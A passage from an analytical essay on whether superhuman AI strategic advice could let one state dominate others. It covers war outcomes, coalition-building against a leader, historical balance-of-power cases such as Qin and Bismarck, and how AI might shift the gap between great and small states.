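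Weisiger also doubts that superior intelligence would win wars between well-matched opponents. A sensible enemy makes its choices hard to predict, so even a perfect strategist would lose some of the time. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a deception that could have ended with the German army surrounded. An AI advisor could have identified the best plan available, but that plan would still have been risky.

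Weisiger's argument is strongest for AI that improves decisions in warfare as it is fought now. It is weaker against Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which one side has weapons several decades more advanced. Weisiger replies that every innovation provokes countermeasures, as drones have in Ukraine, but this holds only while the other side can develop them fast enough. His argument about occupation is stronger, because the United States was decades ahead of the Taliban in military technology and still lost in Afghanistan.

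### Coalitions against the leader

Other states could ally against a leader that threatened them all. In a contribution to Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread, and that when states try to hoard them, coalitions form and share technology until only a handful of factions remain. By his estimate, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A state with a quarter of world output would need only a threefold increase, so his argument applies much more strongly to a company than to the United States.

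Coalitions do not always form in time. In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), William Wohlforth, Richard Little and colleagues studied eight international systems over more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency towards a balance of power. In ancient China, the state of Qin broke up alliances against it by making separate deals with their members, and had conquered all its main rivals by 221 BC.

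A superhuman strategic advisor might help a state prevent or break up coalitions against it. It could predict which states were likely to join, work out what each one wanted, and recommend an offer to the member most likely to leave. Bismarck similarly kept other powers out of three wars while he unified Germany, and then kept France without a major ally for almost 20 years. His success is perhaps the best historical evidence for what Amodei fears. But Kaiser Wilhelm II dismissed him in 1890 and let Germany's treaty with Russia lapse, and by 1894 France and Russia were allies. Although an AI advisor would not retire, a new leader could ignore its advice just as easily.

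Members of a coalition would have advisors too, and even advisors several months out of date could warn them that Norland was offering each of them a separate deal. Forethought describes another reason to refuse. If states with 51 per cent of world output can leave the other 49 per cent behind, a majority within that group can later do the same to the rest of it, so a state that accepts Norland's offer could be left behind later.

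The leader may do better to build a coalition of its own. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output. Forethought thinks the most likely way for one side to outgrow the other is through an alliance that restricts rivals' access to AI. But the United States would have to keep satisfying the allies that supplied essential parts of the technology. The result might be lasting dominance by a bloc, with much less control for any one member.

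### Smaller states

A state that was never going to lead is affected mainly by whether cheap AI advice narrows or widens its gap with the great powers. Suppose a great power has 1,000 trade officials and a small state has 50, a ratio of 20 to 1. If AI adds the work of 200 officials to each state, the ratio falls to 1,200 to 250, or about 5 to 1. If AI instead makes each official three times as productive, the ratio stays at 20 to 1. It could rise if the great power can afford far more computing power or has better secret information.

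Advice probably resembles the first case more than most uses of AI do. A small foreign ministry may have nobody who knows a particular country or area of trade law, and a model can fill that gap for a few dollars. Inexperienced *Diplomacy* players also gained more from an AI advisor than veterans did. Further queries to the same model would do much less for a large ministry that already has specialists. But a small state with weak institutions would struggle to carry out the advice.

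Research and industry are more likely to widen the gap. According to Segal, the United States produced 40 notable AI models in 2024, China 15 and Europe three. The European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states hope to depend less on the two leaders by becoming strong in one part of the industry, such as chips, energy or data centres. Segal doubts that this will work if training continues to need enormous amounts of money and computing power. If AI also begins to improve itself rapidly, he thinks these countries may never catch up. Pruet and colleagues observe in a paper for OpenAI that long-run economic shifts have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons have, which makes the prospect of never catching up a serious one.

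Forethought is more hopeful about countries with useful factories. American companies may own the best AI, but most of the world's workers and machines are elsewhere, so the companies will want to sell their services abroad. An American AI might direct German workers to build robots in a German factory. If several AI companies compete for the contract, the German firm could keep most of the profit, and the robots would be in Germany. A country with few factories and only one supplier of AI would have much less bargaining power.
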